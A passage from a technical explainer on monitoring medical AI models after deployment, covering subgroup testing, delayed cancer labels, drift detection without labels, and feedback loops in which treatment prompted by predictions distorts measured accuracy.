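An analyst who does not know which subgroup to check can check many. If the analyst tests 100 subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about five will set off an alarm even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Monthly testing would produce about 60 false alarms a year, and staff who investigate them will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

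The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, which leaves 0.05% for each. This makes real faults harder to detect. In the invented example, the analyst would need six errors among the 13 subgroup patients to raise the alarm, instead of three, and the power would fall from 80% to about 17%. Restoring it to 80% would take 33 subgroup patients, or about 6,600 patients in all.

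That is still far fewer than 240,000, so the search is worthwhile if the affected subgroup is on the list. But the list grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups, because each can be present, absent or ignored. The list also can't include a subgroup defined by something nobody recorded.

Kelly and colleagues compared their system with the first human reader in many subgroups, without correcting for the number of comparisons. In two subgroups, they could not rule out that the system's sensitivity was more than five percentage points lower than the reader's. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the system's sensitivity was seven points higher, but the confidence interval ranged from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The other subgroup, women of mixed ethnicity, had only 21 cancers. The researchers estimate that a firm answer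 requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 1% of the study, so a firm answer for them would have required a study of at least a million women.

Whether a study can settle the question also depends on the type of error. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms taken at Johns Hopkins after it adopted a system called Transpara. About a fifth of the women had either had breast surgery or carried a small metal clip from a biopsy. Among women without cancer, the system put about 6% of this group in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% of the others. The difference was clear because each group included thousands of women, although the combined rate was only 3.4%.

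The evidence on missed cancers is much weaker. If an intermediate or elevated score counts as detection, the system detected 90.5% of cancers in women who had had surgery, 90.0% in those with clips and 92.1% in the rest. Ambinder and colleagues conclude that its sensitivity was preserved, but the first two figures are based on only 21 and 20 cancers. Their confidence intervals extend down to 71% and 70%, so the system could be missing more than a quarter of the cancers in these women.

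### SHIFT

Another way to limit false alarms is to search for a subgroup in one part of the data and test it in another. SHIFT, a method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), uses this approach to compare a model's errors in two settings, such as two hospitals or two periods.

Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in accuracy worth investigating. The analyst then splits the data from each setting in two. Software uses one part to estimate how often the model is wrong about each kind of patient in the old and new settings, and to pick a candidate subgroup whose error rate seems to have risen by more than the chosen amount. The other part is used only to test that candidate. Because the method tests only one subgroup, it does not need to correct for thousands of comparisons. But each step has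 less data, and the method can miss a real problem if it picks a poor candidate.

For a subgroup A, SHIFT divides the rise in the error rate into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_0[Z_0 \mid A]}_{\text{different patients}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid A]}_{\text{different outcomes for similar patients}}$$

Here Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for a patient with given inputs in the old and new settings, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the patients in each setting. The method tests each part separately. If either part exceeds the chosen limit, a second stage looks for one or a few variables that could explain it. This stage keeps a variable as a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset tends to leave more candidates for a person to check.

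When the researchers changed the outcomes for only 7.8% of simulated patients, overall accuracy fell by just 0.5%. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. When they changed the inputs instead, SHIFT detected the problem in 94% of datasets, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. Finding the affected patients was harder, and in the second case SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with an accuracy of only 41.9%.

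The researchers also tested a model that predicts readmission for patients with heart failure. They moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the drop that SHIFT had attributed to differences between the patients was no longer significant.

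That was a useful discovery, but the subgroup was not rare. In all their experiments, Singh and colleagues set the minimum subgroup size at 5%, ten times the size of the subgroup in the invented example. They recommend subgroups of at least 100 patients, which for a subgroup of 0.5% would take 20,000 patients with known outcomes in each setting.

### Cancers diagnosed after screening

Adding patients to a validation study does not help if their outcomes are not yet known. In the NHS study by Kelly and colleagues, screening itself found only 876 of the 2,001 breast cancers counted over 39 months. Another 336 were interval cancers, found between screening visits, and 789 were found at the next visit. The system missed roughly 920 of the cancers, including about 840 that screening had not found either. A validation that ended with the screening visit would have counted those 840 as correct negatives.

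Early labels can also make an improvement look larger than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%.

A late diagnosis does not always mean that the model or the radiologist made a mistake, because the tumour may not have been visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who reviewed the earlier images of 119 Swiss interval cancers saw signs of cancer in 31%. In a British study, *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, reviewers judged that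 screening had missed 13% of the interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* puts 17% of 46 cases in the clearest category of error, but another 22% had slight signs that the reviewers considered significant. The number of errors counted therefore depends on how strictly reviewers judge the old images, as well as on the length of follow-up.

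Whether an error is discovered also depends on who has further tests. MRI scans offered to women at high risk found nine of the 18 interval cancers in the Johns Hopkins study. Similar tumours in women who had no MRI might not have been found until later. The system had given ten of the 18 women an intermediate or elevated score, but had marked the cancer in only three.

Human checks can also discard a correct early warning. In many screening programmes, a panel decides what to do when two readers disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that such panels overruled some of the AI's recalls of women who were later found to have cancer. Until the women were diagnosed, those recalls would have looked like false alarms.

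The MASAI trial in Sweden shows how long a reliable answer can take. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and compared screening by radiologists supported by the AI system Transpara with standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval-cancer results more than three years after enrolment ended. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

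ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. The comparison rests on 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did meet its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that it did not set out to measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless tumours, so its effect on both is unknown.

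The software can change before a trial's late outcomes are known. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, while the Norwegian comparison included version 2.1. MASAI's late outcomes are good evidence about the older version, but a hospital that installs the newer one has to assume they still apply. Until the hospital has late outcomes of its own, it can monitor only early signs such as the recall rate.

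### Pooling patients across hospitals

Hospitals can collect rare cases faster by combining their records. In seven months, screening at Johns Hopkins found 18 cancers in women who had had breast surgery. Collecting the 150 to 200 that Kelly and colleagues recommend would take eight to eleven institutions of that size over the same period. Pooling makes most sense for a fault that depends on the patient, such as misreading a surgical scar, because such a fault should occur in much the same way at every hospital.

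Averaging results across hospitals makes less sense when the results depend on how each hospital works. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines six studies that compared recall rates with and without AI. On average, AI reduced recalls by 5%, with a confidence interval from 19% fewer to 12% more. But recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one, so the average describes neither programme. Chance explained only about 9% of the variation between the studies. The review attributes the differences to each programme's threshold and its way of settling disagreements. It does not average the savings in radiologists' time because they also depend on the threshold each programme chooses.

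Workflows can differ even within one national service. In the retrospective study, four of the five NHS services sent between 2.7% and 5.6% of cases to a panel, while the fifth sent 12.1%. Records can also differ between hospitals. Simply merging the data from the two hospitals in the readmission study would have put two different counts of emergency visits under one name.

Pooling can also dilute a local fault. In a hypothetical example, a model's error rate is 30% at one hospital and 5% at each of 49 others of the same size. The pooled rate is 5.5%, which looks like a slight decline in performance everywhere. Reporting each hospital separately avoids this, but each estimate is then only as precise as that hospital's own data allow.

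The number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose ten randomly chosen hospitals each test a model on 300 patients and find no failures. If failures strike patients independently, the rule of three applies to all 3,000 patients and gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. But if the fault occurs only with a certain scanner, and would be obvious at any hospital that has one, the sample is effectively ten hospitals, and the corresponding upper bound is 26% of all hospitals.

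## Detecting change when outcomes are late or missing

Until outcomes are known, a hospital can see a model's inputs and predictions but not whether the predictions were right. In the London mammography pilot, two weeks of recall rates were enough to show that the thresholds needed changing. Label-free monitoring extends this approach to any quantity a hospital can calculate without outcome labels.

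A hospital can track a model's inputs, such as patients' ages, the share of missing blood tests or the brightness of X-rays. It can also track the model's outputs, such as the number of alerts a day, and its confidence, meaning how close its predicted probabilities are to 0% or 100%. None of these measures shows whether a change is causing errors. To find out, the hospital can compare the model's predictions with those of other models, or estimate its accuracy from the predicted probabilities.

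### An input-shift test on chest X-rays

Simple checks can catch large changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. The method detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's and a switch from chest X-rays to images of other body parts.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, looked for subtler changes. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a network that predicts 14 findings. Their most sensitive test works as follows:

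1. Draw 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.
2. Compress each image into 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to summarise images, and add the classifier's 14 outputs.
3. Measure the distance between the two groups.
4. Pool the images, split them at random into two new groups and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
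5. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(x'_j) \right\|^2$$

Here x and x′ are the old and new images, and φ turns each into a longer list of features. Comparing the averages of these features can reveal differences in the data's spread or shape as well as its average.

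The first wave of covid-19 changed who came for X-rays and what the images showed, in ways obvious to radiologists. The test flagged both the start and the end of the wave, each with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over its findings, barely changed, but the classifier may still have been affected, because an average can hide changes in individual findings. When the researchers varied the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more. The outcome labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and radiologists may have written those reports differently because of the pandemic.

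The test was much more sensitive to some changes than to others. Replacing 5% of the new images with images of patients aged 18 to 35 set off an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected an influx of men once images of men replaced 40% of the new images, but with 500 it never did. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

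The choice of reference period also affects which changes the test can detect. In the covid-19 experiment, the reference period moved forward with time, so the test could have missed a slow drift, because each period would have differed only slightly from its reference. A fixed reference would catch slow drift, but it would also keep triggering alarms for a change that staff had already investigated and accepted.

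### Change without error, and error without change

An input-shift test detects a difference between two sets of patients. The hospital can use the result to draw a conclusion about accuracy only if it assumes that this kind of difference makes the model less accurate.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a case in which that assumption is certainly false. They used two public chest X-ray networks, each of which converts an image into 1,024 internal numbers, h. A final layer with fixed weights W and b then calculates the outputs:

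$$z = Wh + b$$

If a model computes its outputs as Wh + b from internal numbers h, adding a change δ for which Wδ = 0 alters the internal numbers but not the outputs. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, and one that tracked the outputs never did. All six alarms were about harmless changes, because every prediction stayed the same.

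The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and brightening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To find out which signals predicted harm, they measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The shift in the average predicted probabilities predicted this rise best, with less than half the error of a baseline that assumed the average rise seen with other kinds of alteration. The internal monitor did no better than this baseline. For falls in AUC, however, a version of the internal monitor ranked best, so the best signal to use depends on which kind of error matters.

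Both networks had AUCs below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75, but the researchers kept them and disclosed the decision. In two other networks with AUCs above 0.75, an internal monitor could also respond to changes that did not affect the outputs. The changes were artificial, so the percentages do not estimate how often a hospital's alarms would be false.

The more dangerous problem is a shortcut that is already part of the baseline, because a monitor that looks for change cannot detect it. Suppose a model detects chest tubes, which are used to treat collapsed lungs, instead of the collapsed lungs themselves. If the hospital's patients and treatment stay the same, the X-rays in the twelfth month will look like those in the first, and the model will miss untreated patients at the same rate.

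The four possible combinations, with invented examples, are:

| | The model makes serious errors | The model works as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change** | A new scanner lacks the mark that the model relied on | A new file format alters the images in ways the model ignores |
| **Inputs stay the same** | The model has missed collapsed lungs without chest tubes since the first day | Nothing has happened |

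A shortcut that monitoring could not detect can become detectable when a hospital replaces its scanner. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers gave it images from a different manufacturer's machines, a drift test raised an alarm and the AUC fell. The network may have relied on a shortcut, or it may never have learned to read such images. Staff could not tell which from the alarm alone, but it gave them a reason to investigate.

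Comparing a hospital's first patients with the developer's training data, instead of with the hospital's later patients, can reveal some problems on the first day. It cannot reveal a shortcut that is equally common in the training data and among the first patients.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A well-calibrated model's probabilities contain an estimate of its own accuracy. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, discusses confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), a method from the open-source project NannyML that uses this fact. If $p_i$ is the predicted risk for patient i, the expected number of true alerts is the sum of the risks of the flagged patients, so

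$$\widehat{PPV} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{flagged}} p_i}{\text{number flagged}}$$

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Their average predicted risk is 40%, and the average for the other 900 is 2%. The expected counts are 40 true alerts, 60 false alerts and 18 missed cases. The estimated PPV is therefore 40%, and the estimated sensitivity is 40/58, or 69%. If healthier patients arrive and the average predicted risk of flagged patients drops to 30%, the estimated PPV falls to 30% before any outcomes are known.

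The method assumes that the model is still well calibrated for current patients. Suppose a new illness produces the same symptoms, and only 20 of the 100 flagged patients now have the outcome. The real PPV has halved to 20%, but the predicted risks have not changed, so the estimate is still 40%. Solozobov calls this circular because the estimate becomes unreliable when a hospital most needs it, and typically makes the model look better than it is.

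A correct performance estimate may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. For the hypothetical model that recognised only which of two hospitals took an X-ray, CBPE would correctly estimate an AUC of about 0.75 without showing that the model used no information about the patients' lungs.

### Disagreement between models

Models that perform equally well on familiar patients can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, as the ten versions of the eye-disease model did with a new camera. If such models start to disagree more often, this may therefore indicate that the training data are no longer enough to determine the right answer.

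Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developer fits a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The average prediction is the one that doctors see.
2. **Calibrate.** Software takes a batch of m patients similar to those in the training data and draws K alternative sets of predictions from the plausible range. For each set, it calculates the share of patients whose alternative prediction differs from the main one, and records the largest share. Repeating this with many batches gives the normal range.
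3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of new patients, and raises an alarm if the largest share exceeds, say, 90% of the values recorded earlier.

With $\bar{y}_i$ for the main prediction and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ for the alternative in set k, the recorded value is

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}$$

The hospital does not need the training data once the model is in use, which avoids a privacy problem.

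The researchers tested D3M on data where they knew accuracy had fallen. On microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals, it detected the drop 89% of the time with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. It did worse on heart-disease records from several hospitals, detecting the drop 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely across random seeds. A simpler test, which trains a classifier to tell the original patients from the new ones, reached 98% with 50 patients. But that test flags any difference between the groups, including the harmless ones that D3M is mainly meant to ignore.

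The researchers tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days for patients in general internal medicine. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients outside that age range, accuracy dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

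The mathematical guarantees for D3M apply to an idealised version and assume that the correct answer for a given set of inputs does not change after deployment. Shortcuts are a further difficulty because D3M's alternative predictions all come from versions of one network that differ only in the last layer. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the predictions' diversity. If the earlier layers encode a scanner's mark but not the disease, the alternatives will probably all rely on the mark and agree with one another.

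Hospitals also can't easily add D3M to a commercial product, because it requires access to the network during training. Stanford's ensemble monitoring model needs only the product's output. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (May 2026), describes how it checks software that looks for bleeding in the brain on scans. Five networks with different designs assess the same scan. The radiologist uses the share that agree with the commercial product to decide whether to have more, the same or less confidence in its answer. Low agreement is a cue to look again or ask a colleague.

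Fang and colleagues tested this on nearly 3,000 scans. The alerts improved accuracy however common bleeds were when the product reported a bleed, but when it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common they were. In a hypothetical case where the alerts flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, if 100 of 1,000 negative answers are wrong, the radiologist gets 80 useful alerts and 90 false ones. If only 5 are wrong, the radiologist gets 4 useful alerts and about 100 false ones. The brief gives no figures for the gains in accuracy, so their size is hard to judge.

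The method assumes that the five networks do not share the product's mistakes. Most of the monitor's own errors involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which human readers also find difficult. The monitor's performance also differed by sex, age and race. Using different designs offers little protection against a shortcut if all the networks learn from similar data, because each may find the same one. Agreement of 100% would then reassure the radiologist about a wrong answer. Training the networks also requires labelled scans for each use, so the monitor works without labels only once it is running.

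### The identical-inputs argument

Each of these methods needs an assumption to turn a signal into a conclusion about accuracy. This is a basic limit, which no better algorithm can remove:

1. A label-free method calculates its result from the inputs and from models that are already fixed. Outputs, confidence and disagreement all depend on the inputs in this way.
2. Two hospitals can have the same distribution of inputs but a different relation between inputs and outcome.
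3. Apart from chance, the method will then give the same result at both hospitals.
4. The model can be accurate at one hospital and inaccurate at the other.
5. Therefore, the method cannot tell which hospital has the accurate model without an assumption about how inputs relate to the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 200 at each have a certain shadow on the lung. A model gives those 200 a pneumonia risk of 80% and flags them. At the first hospital, 160 of them have pneumonia, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80%. At the second, many patients have old scars that look the same on an X-ray, and only 40 of the 200 have pneumonia, a PPV of 20%. But the number of alerts, the model's confidence and its disagreement with any other model are the same at both hospitals, and confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) gives an estimated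 PPV of 80% for each.

The same argument applies to one hospital at two different times. In practice, though, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome often comes with a change in the inputs. Covid-19 changed what a fever meant, but it also changed who was in hospital, and the number of sepsis alerts rose. Recording more information can also help. If the second hospital recorded which patients had old scars, its inputs would no longer match the first hospital's. A hospital can reasonably hope that a label-free monitor will catch many harmful changes, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that none has occurred.

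Solozobov tested the limit on about 590,000 payment transactions with simulated changes. A combination of indicators that don't use outcome labels detected every change that affected the inputs but missed changes that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) report a similar result in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They studied a model that predicts whether someone working in technology has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In a simulator built from real health survey answers, they gradually halved the strength of the link between a condition interfering with work and the person seeking treatment. The model's PPV fell from 78% to 69%, but tests on the three most influential inputs never raised an alarm, and neither did a method that looks for unusual combinations of inputs.

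Another monitor, which tracked the largest change in any of the 22 inputs, raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps. One of these alarms came when the PPV was at its highest. The simulation had not altered how the inputs were generated, so the alarms came from random variation between samples. A hospital that checked only whether the monitor raised an alarm might have concluded that it had detected the decline.

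### What a delay costs

Once outcome labels arrive, a hospital can measure accuracy directly, but the result describes past patients. Lafrance and colleagues measured the effect of delayed labels in the same simulation. They assumed 300 predictions a day and 500 per step, so the simulation covered about five weeks. Their detector raised an alarm when the PPV fell by more than five percentage points.

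| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | Step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | None during the simulation |

The last result depends on the length of the simulation. With a delay of a month, only the labels for the first three steps had arrived by the end, and the decline in those steps was too small to detect. If the simulation had continued, the detector would have fired at about step 24, or day 40. So the delay would have postponed detection rather than prevented it, but the model would have made another 9,000 predictions in the meantime. For a mammography system whose missed cancers appear over the next two or three years, the number would be far larger. Treatment may also have changed some outcomes by the time they arrive.

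### Deciding in advance how many labels to collect

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that most monitoring is manual, sporadic and too late. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals to use formal tests with known error rates and make the best use of scarce labels.

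For accuracy, the hospital first chooses a tolerance, τ, the largest decline that it considers clinically acceptable. If $M_0$ is the model's performance before deployment and $M_1$ its performance now, the test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

The tolerance keeps a very large hospital from raising an alarm about a real but trivial decline. It also lets a hospital work out beforehand how many labels it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model was right about 90% of patients and the hospital will tolerate a fall to 85%. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, it needs about 340 labelled patients. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 90. If experts can label 30 patients a week, the hospital will need about 11 weeks for the smaller decline and three for the larger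 one.

These error rates apply to a single test. Repeating it every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does, so Dolin and colleagues recommend methods designed for repeated testing.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change in the data first, and testing accuracy only if there is one. Kore and colleagues similarly suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money, but a shortcut that was there from the start will not set off a test that looks only at inputs. Dolin and colleagues include a test for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, but that test needs labels too. They acknowledge that an input test assumes this relation has stayed the same, which is usually impossible to verify without testing it directly. A hospital therefore needs to label some patients on a fixed schedule, whether or not an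 alarm has sounded.

### Random samples for expert review

A hospital can regularly ask experts to label a random sample of recent patients. Unlike input monitoring, this measures the model's error rate as well as any change in it. If a model has been wrong about 20% of patients since the first day, the sample will show an error rate of about 20%. This method also avoids the identical-inputs problem because the experts supply some of the missing outcomes, but it does not identify the causes of the errors.

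The sample has to represent current patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men and experts check the alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month. The experts find 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, so 9% of alerts are wrong. If the population changes to 90% women but the hospital keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women, its estimate will stay at 9% while the true share is about 19%. (Kore and colleagues instead give 9.8% and 23%, which are ratios of wrong alerts to right ones.) An input monitor can warn the hospital that its sampling plan is out of date.

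Label-free signals can also help experts spend their time on the patients most likely to reveal errors. In an invented example, a group of models disagrees about 100 of 1,000 patients. Experts review 50 of those 100 and find 10 errors, then review 50 of the other 900 and find 1. Simply dividing 11 errors by 100 reviews would give an error rate of 11%. But each patient in the first group stands for 2 patients and each in the second for 18, so the estimated total is

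$$10 \times 2 + 1 \times 18 = 38 \text{ errors}$$

or 3.8%. Nearly half of this estimate depends on a single error, so the hospital should review more of the patients about whom the models agree before relying on it. Leaving those patients out altogether would hide any error that all the models share.

A random sample is less informative about missed cases when the outcome is uncommon. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model missed 40 of the 200 with the outcome. A random sample of 340 patients would contain about five true alerts and one missed case, too few to estimate sensitivity. Rare subgroups pose the same problem.

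Using software to label more patients is cheaper, but the same change may affect both the software and the model. Kore and colleagues mention evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If more obese patients arrive, software that extracts labels from doctors' notes could become less accurate and hide a change in the model's performance.

Experts can label only what they can already see, such as a collapsed lung on today's X-ray. They can't tell from a discharge record whether a patient will be back within 30 days.

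## When treatment alters the outcomes used for monitoring

After 30 days, a hospital will know which patients came back. By then, staff may have acted on the model's predictions, for example by phoning high-risk patients at home, and some of those patients will have stayed well because of the call. The outcome labels are complete and correct, but they don't show what would have happened without the model.

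### Interfering medical interventions

An interfering medical intervention is a treatment, prompted by a prediction, that changes the outcome later used to score that prediction. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in discussing a model that predicts unplanned readmission. A clinician who sees a high predicted risk can book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and the appointment may prevent the readmission. A high predicted risk can also make readmission more likely, because a hospital may be quicker to readmit someone from the emergency department if the model has already classified that patient as high-risk.

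Past treatment in the training data is a different problem from an interfering intervention. In the asthma case, doctors were already giving intensive care before any model existed, so a model trained on the results stays accurate as long as that care stays the same. An interfering intervention starts when the model is put into use, and it can change the measured accuracy on the first day, even if the patients and their illnesses have not changed.

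Verification bias arises when a test result influences whether a patient gets the definitive test, such as a biopsy. It affects who gets an outcome label but does not change the outcome. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have cancer, and a model flags 200 people, 80 of them with cancer. All 200 have a biopsy, but only 40 of the other 800 do, chosen at random. Those 40 biopsies find one cancer, although the 800 include 20 people with cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the model appears to have a sensitivity of 99% (80 of 81), but its true sensitivity is 80% (80 of 100). The hospital can correct this by counting each biopsy in the unflagged group as 20 people, or by doing more biopsies. But no later test can show whether a patient who had a follow-up appointment would have been readmitted without it.

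### A useful model that looks broken

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Under usual care, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would have the outcome. The hospital turns on the alerts, and staff give every flagged patient a treatment that halves the risk. Now 200 of the flagged patients have the outcome instead of 400, so the observed PPV falls from 40% to 20%.

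| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUC (flagged or not) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Patients with the outcome | 580 | 380 |

Every measure of accuracy has become worse because the model's predictions lead to treatment that prevents the outcome. A committee that saw only the first three rows might switch the model off, and 200 more patients in every 10,000 would then have the outcome.

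A model that had really failed could produce the same PPV. In the earlier example of a new illness with familiar symptoms, the PPV also fell from 40% to 20%, and nobody benefited. If staff treat a share q of the flagged patients, regardless of how ill each one is, and the treatment removes a fraction r of the risk, then

$$PPV_{\text{observed}} = PPV_{\text{untreated}} \times (1 - q\,r)$$

If everyone is treated and treatment halves the risk, an untreated PPV of 40% becomes an observed PPV of 40% × 0.5, or 20%. The observed PPV is also 20% if the untreated PPV is 20% and the treatment has no effect. Accuracy monitoring measures only the observed PPV, the left-hand side of the equation. Treatment records can give q, which helps a little. If staff gave the treatment no more often after the alerts went live than before, treatment is unlikely to have caused the fall. If they gave it much more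 often, the hospital still has to find out how well it worked.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an American sepsis alert, estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which its alerts led clinicians to order the first antibiotics more often and sooner, and in which the system reduced organ failure and deaths in hospital. If antibiotics prevent septic shock in a flagged patient, the recorded outcome is the same as for a patient who would never have developed it. How readily clinicians engaged with the alerts also depended on their previous experience of them, so the extent to which treatment distorts the monitoring data may change as clinicians' trust changes.

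### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit no longer get it, while those who still do gain nothing from it.

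Put invented numbers on this, with 100 patients in each group. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of those with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without it, survival in the fast group falls to 30%. For a model that gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones:

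$$AUC_{\text{before}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{70}{120} + \tfrac{50}{80}\right) \approx 0.60 \qquad AUC_{\text{after}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{70}{100} + \tfrac{70}{100}\right) = 0.70$$

Average survival has fallen from 60% to 50%, yet the model appears to have improved, because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the groups and made them easier to rank.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical model is used to decide who is a candidate for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, which rules out some people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive it. If the technology improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will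 not find out, because it does not use ECMO on them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) notes that doctors face this problem even without software, because when they withdraw a treatment as futile and the patient dies, the death seems to prove them right. The worry about AI is that a model could then learn from the outcomes of its own decisions.

A prediction can spoil the evidence about its own accuracy even without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which make the outcome match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which change only how the outcome came about. A prophecy is operative when a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment but would have died anyway. No one died unnecessarily, but the death can't test the prediction, because the patient would probably have died after the withdrawal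 whether or not the prediction was correct.

### What van Amsterdam and colleagues prove

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define both halves of "harmful self-fulfilling prophecy" precisely. A model f, together with a threshold λ, sets a treatment policy:

$$\pi_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (treat)} & \text{if } f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (do not treat)} & \text{if } f(x) \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

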